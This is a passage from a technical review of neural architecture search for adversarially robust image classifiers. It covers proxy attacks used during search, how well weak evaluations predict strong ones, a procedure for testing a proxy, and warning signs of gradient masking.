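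Levels of evaluation can also differ in the attack used for training. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) tuned settings such as the learning rate, not architectures. For each trial, their program set the number of training epochs and the number of PGD steps, which ranged from one (equivalent to FGSM) to 20. It used the results of weak training to predict those of strong training.

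For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, errors after FGSM training correlated with errors after PGD-20 training at above 0.95. For a ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers, the correlation was as low as 0.53 at the larger budget. The speed-up over varying only the number of epochs was still greater for the ResNet-18, at 2.1 times compared with 1.28 times for the ResNet-50. A weak proxy can evidently save time if the program learns how the proxy relates to the target. The intermediate levels probably helped too, since errors after training with 5 or 10 steps always correlated with PGD-20 errors at above 0.8.

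### Several attacks in one search

A search may also vary the attack from one candidate to the next. Liu and Jin had five attacks: FGSM, FGSM with a random start, BIM (iterative FGSM), PGD-7, and FGSM images made on another network. Running all five on every candidate would have taken too long, so each new candidate faced one, chosen at random. To make the results comparable, they converted its error rate E under attack i to

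(E − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the error under that attack among 18 hand-designed networks. If those networks averaged 60% error with a standard deviation of 4 points, a candidate with 56% error would score −1, and lower is better. Clean error was the second objective.

The search trained 1,500 candidates separately, each for 15 epochs on 10,000 images with random-start FGSM. This equals 4,500 epochs on the full CIFAR-10 training set, 150 times the 30 epochs each final network received. Liu and Jin list the time needed to train every candidate as a limitation.

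They left CW out because it was too slow, and too strong to separate candidates. Those reasons apply to the original attack, which can enlarge the perturbation until the network makes a mistake, but not to a version that uses CW's score-gap loss with PGD steps inside a fixed perturbation budget. A search over adversarially trained candidates could therefore include that version.

Liu and Jin also ran the search with FGSM as the only attack. After 30 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, the four architectures from the five-attack search averaged 38.0% accuracy under PGD-7, and the three from the FGSM search averaged 37.7%. The best architecture reached 39.7% in the first group and 37.9% in the second. These seven networks, and an eighth from a search on clean accuracy, rank in the same order under FGSM and PGD-7. The better result of the five-attack search is therefore not evidence that FGSM misranks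 architectures, and it may be due to chance because each search was run only once.

Random assignment can also favor networks with misleading gradients. Two of the five attacks take a single step along the candidate's own gradient, so such a network has a two-in-five chance of being tested with an attack that may fail only because the gradient is misleading. Converting the error rates does not correct this.

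Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, shortened their search by leaving out redundant attacks. They considered 11 attacks, including rotations and colour changes, and ran only one attack from any group whose accuracies had a correlation above 0.7. This cut the search from 2.5 to 1.5 GPU days. They then added a prediction model, trained on 200 architectures tested on 100 images each and updated with tests on 5,000 images. This cut the search to 0.5 GPU days, with no visible loss in the final architecture's average accuracy.

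However, they measured the correlations on only five architectures. One merged pair, PGD and an L2 momentum attack, had a correlation of 0.74. With five data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.98, so the two attacks might rank architectures quite differently.

### Testing a proxy before the search

The reliable way to find out whether a proxy suits a search is to try it on a sample from the same search space:

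1. Draw about 50 architectures at random. Add about 20 that the proxy ranks highest among several hundred, and analyse the two groups separately.
2. Score them exactly as the search will, with the same shared weights, short training or random weights.
3. Train each one as the final network will be trained, with at least three random seeds.
4. Attack the trained networks with PGD-20, with a score-gap loss at the same ε, and with AutoAttack. For clean-trained networks, choose an ε small enough to leave differences in accuracy.
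5. For each of these attacks, compute ρ and P@K between the proxy and the accuracy, with K equal to the planned length of the shortlist. Do the same for clean accuracy and the number of parameters, which the proxy should beat.

With 50 architectures, an observed ρ of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.82, which is narrow enough to tell a mediocre proxy from an excellent one. Ranking the 50 at random would give a P@10 of 0.2.

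If the accuracies from two seeds have a correlation of R, even a perfect proxy can't be expected to have a correlation above √R with the accuracies from one seed. When R = 0.8, this limit is 0.89 for one seed and 0.96 for the average of three, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.85 may be close to the one-seed limit.

The results also help set the length of the shortlist. In the normal model with r = 0.70, the proxy's top 50 of 1,000 candidates include the best one about four times in five. If the best architectures under AutoAttack are scattered through the proxy's ranking, the search needs a longer shortlist or another proxy.

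The test is feasible for small networks. Wu and colleagues needed about 1.8 GPU hours to train and attack each network in NAS-RobBench-201, so 70 architectures with three seeds would take about 16 GPU days. If each network instead took the 80 hours Liu and Jin report for PGD training on CIFAR-10, the test would take 700 GPU days and would require a smaller sample or narrower networks.

Researchers can look up results in NAS-RobBench-201 without training any networks, and can do the same for clean-trained networks in the dataset of Jung and colleagues. They can also use either one to simulate the whole two-stage search. High agreement between the screening score and stronger attacks in NAS-RobBench-201 is only a minimum requirement, though, because clean accuracy does almost as well there.

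### Signs of a false score

Some false scores are recognisable from a few extra attacks on the shortlist. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists seven relations that should hold when gradients are reliable. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that reasonable single-step attacks should give similar results. The following table turns the most useful checks into warning signs:

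| Comparison | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Black-box and white-box attacks at the same ε | The black-box attack lowers accuracy more |
| Images made on another network and on the candidate itself | The other network's images do more damage |
| One step and many steps | Accuracy is higher under the multi-step attack, or far lower |
| More steps at the same ε | Accuracy rises, or is still falling at 100 steps |
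| Larger ε | Accuracy rises |
| ε as large as the whole pixel range | Accuracy stays above chance |

A black-box attack doing better than a white-box attack is a sign of gradient masking. The white-box attacker has everything the black-box attacker has, plus the gradients, so if it does worse, the gradients are not helping. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* found signs of masking in networks trained with Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, two of the three training methods whose networks lost the most accuracy under the searched attack on the A^3D platform.

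A network can still be robust when a black-box attack lowers its accuracy more than white-box attacks do. *Square Attack* (2019) reports lower accuracies than white-box attacks had found on some robust MNIST networks, including one that still classified 92.58% of the images correctly under the black-box attack. The white-box attacks had missed some adversarial examples that more restarts or another loss might have found.

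The published results of the searches above contain two of these signs. In Liu and Jin's tests on CIFAR-10, one network had 40% accuracy under FGSM, 38% under PGD-7 and 74% under BIM. BIM and PGD-7 used the same ε, step size and number of steps, and differed only in the random start. The 36-point gap between them therefore suggests a fault in how the BIM attack ran. BIM accuracy also ranks the eight networks in nearly the same order as clean accuracy (ρ = 0.95). If the search picked BIM for a candidate, the resulting score may have been little more than a second measure of clean accuracy.

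The other case is an architecture from the bi-fidelity search, which Liu and colleagues retrained on photographs of house numbers. Its accuracy was 90.6% under FGSM, 85.7% under PGD-7, 73.7% under PGD-20 and 66.3% under PGD-100. It led the other networks under every attack they ran, and they present its results as far superior. But its margin over the next-best network shrank from 7.3 points under PGD-7 to 5.1 under PGD-100, and its accuracy was still falling at PGD-100. Testing it with Square Attack or a score-gap loss would show how much of the lead is real.
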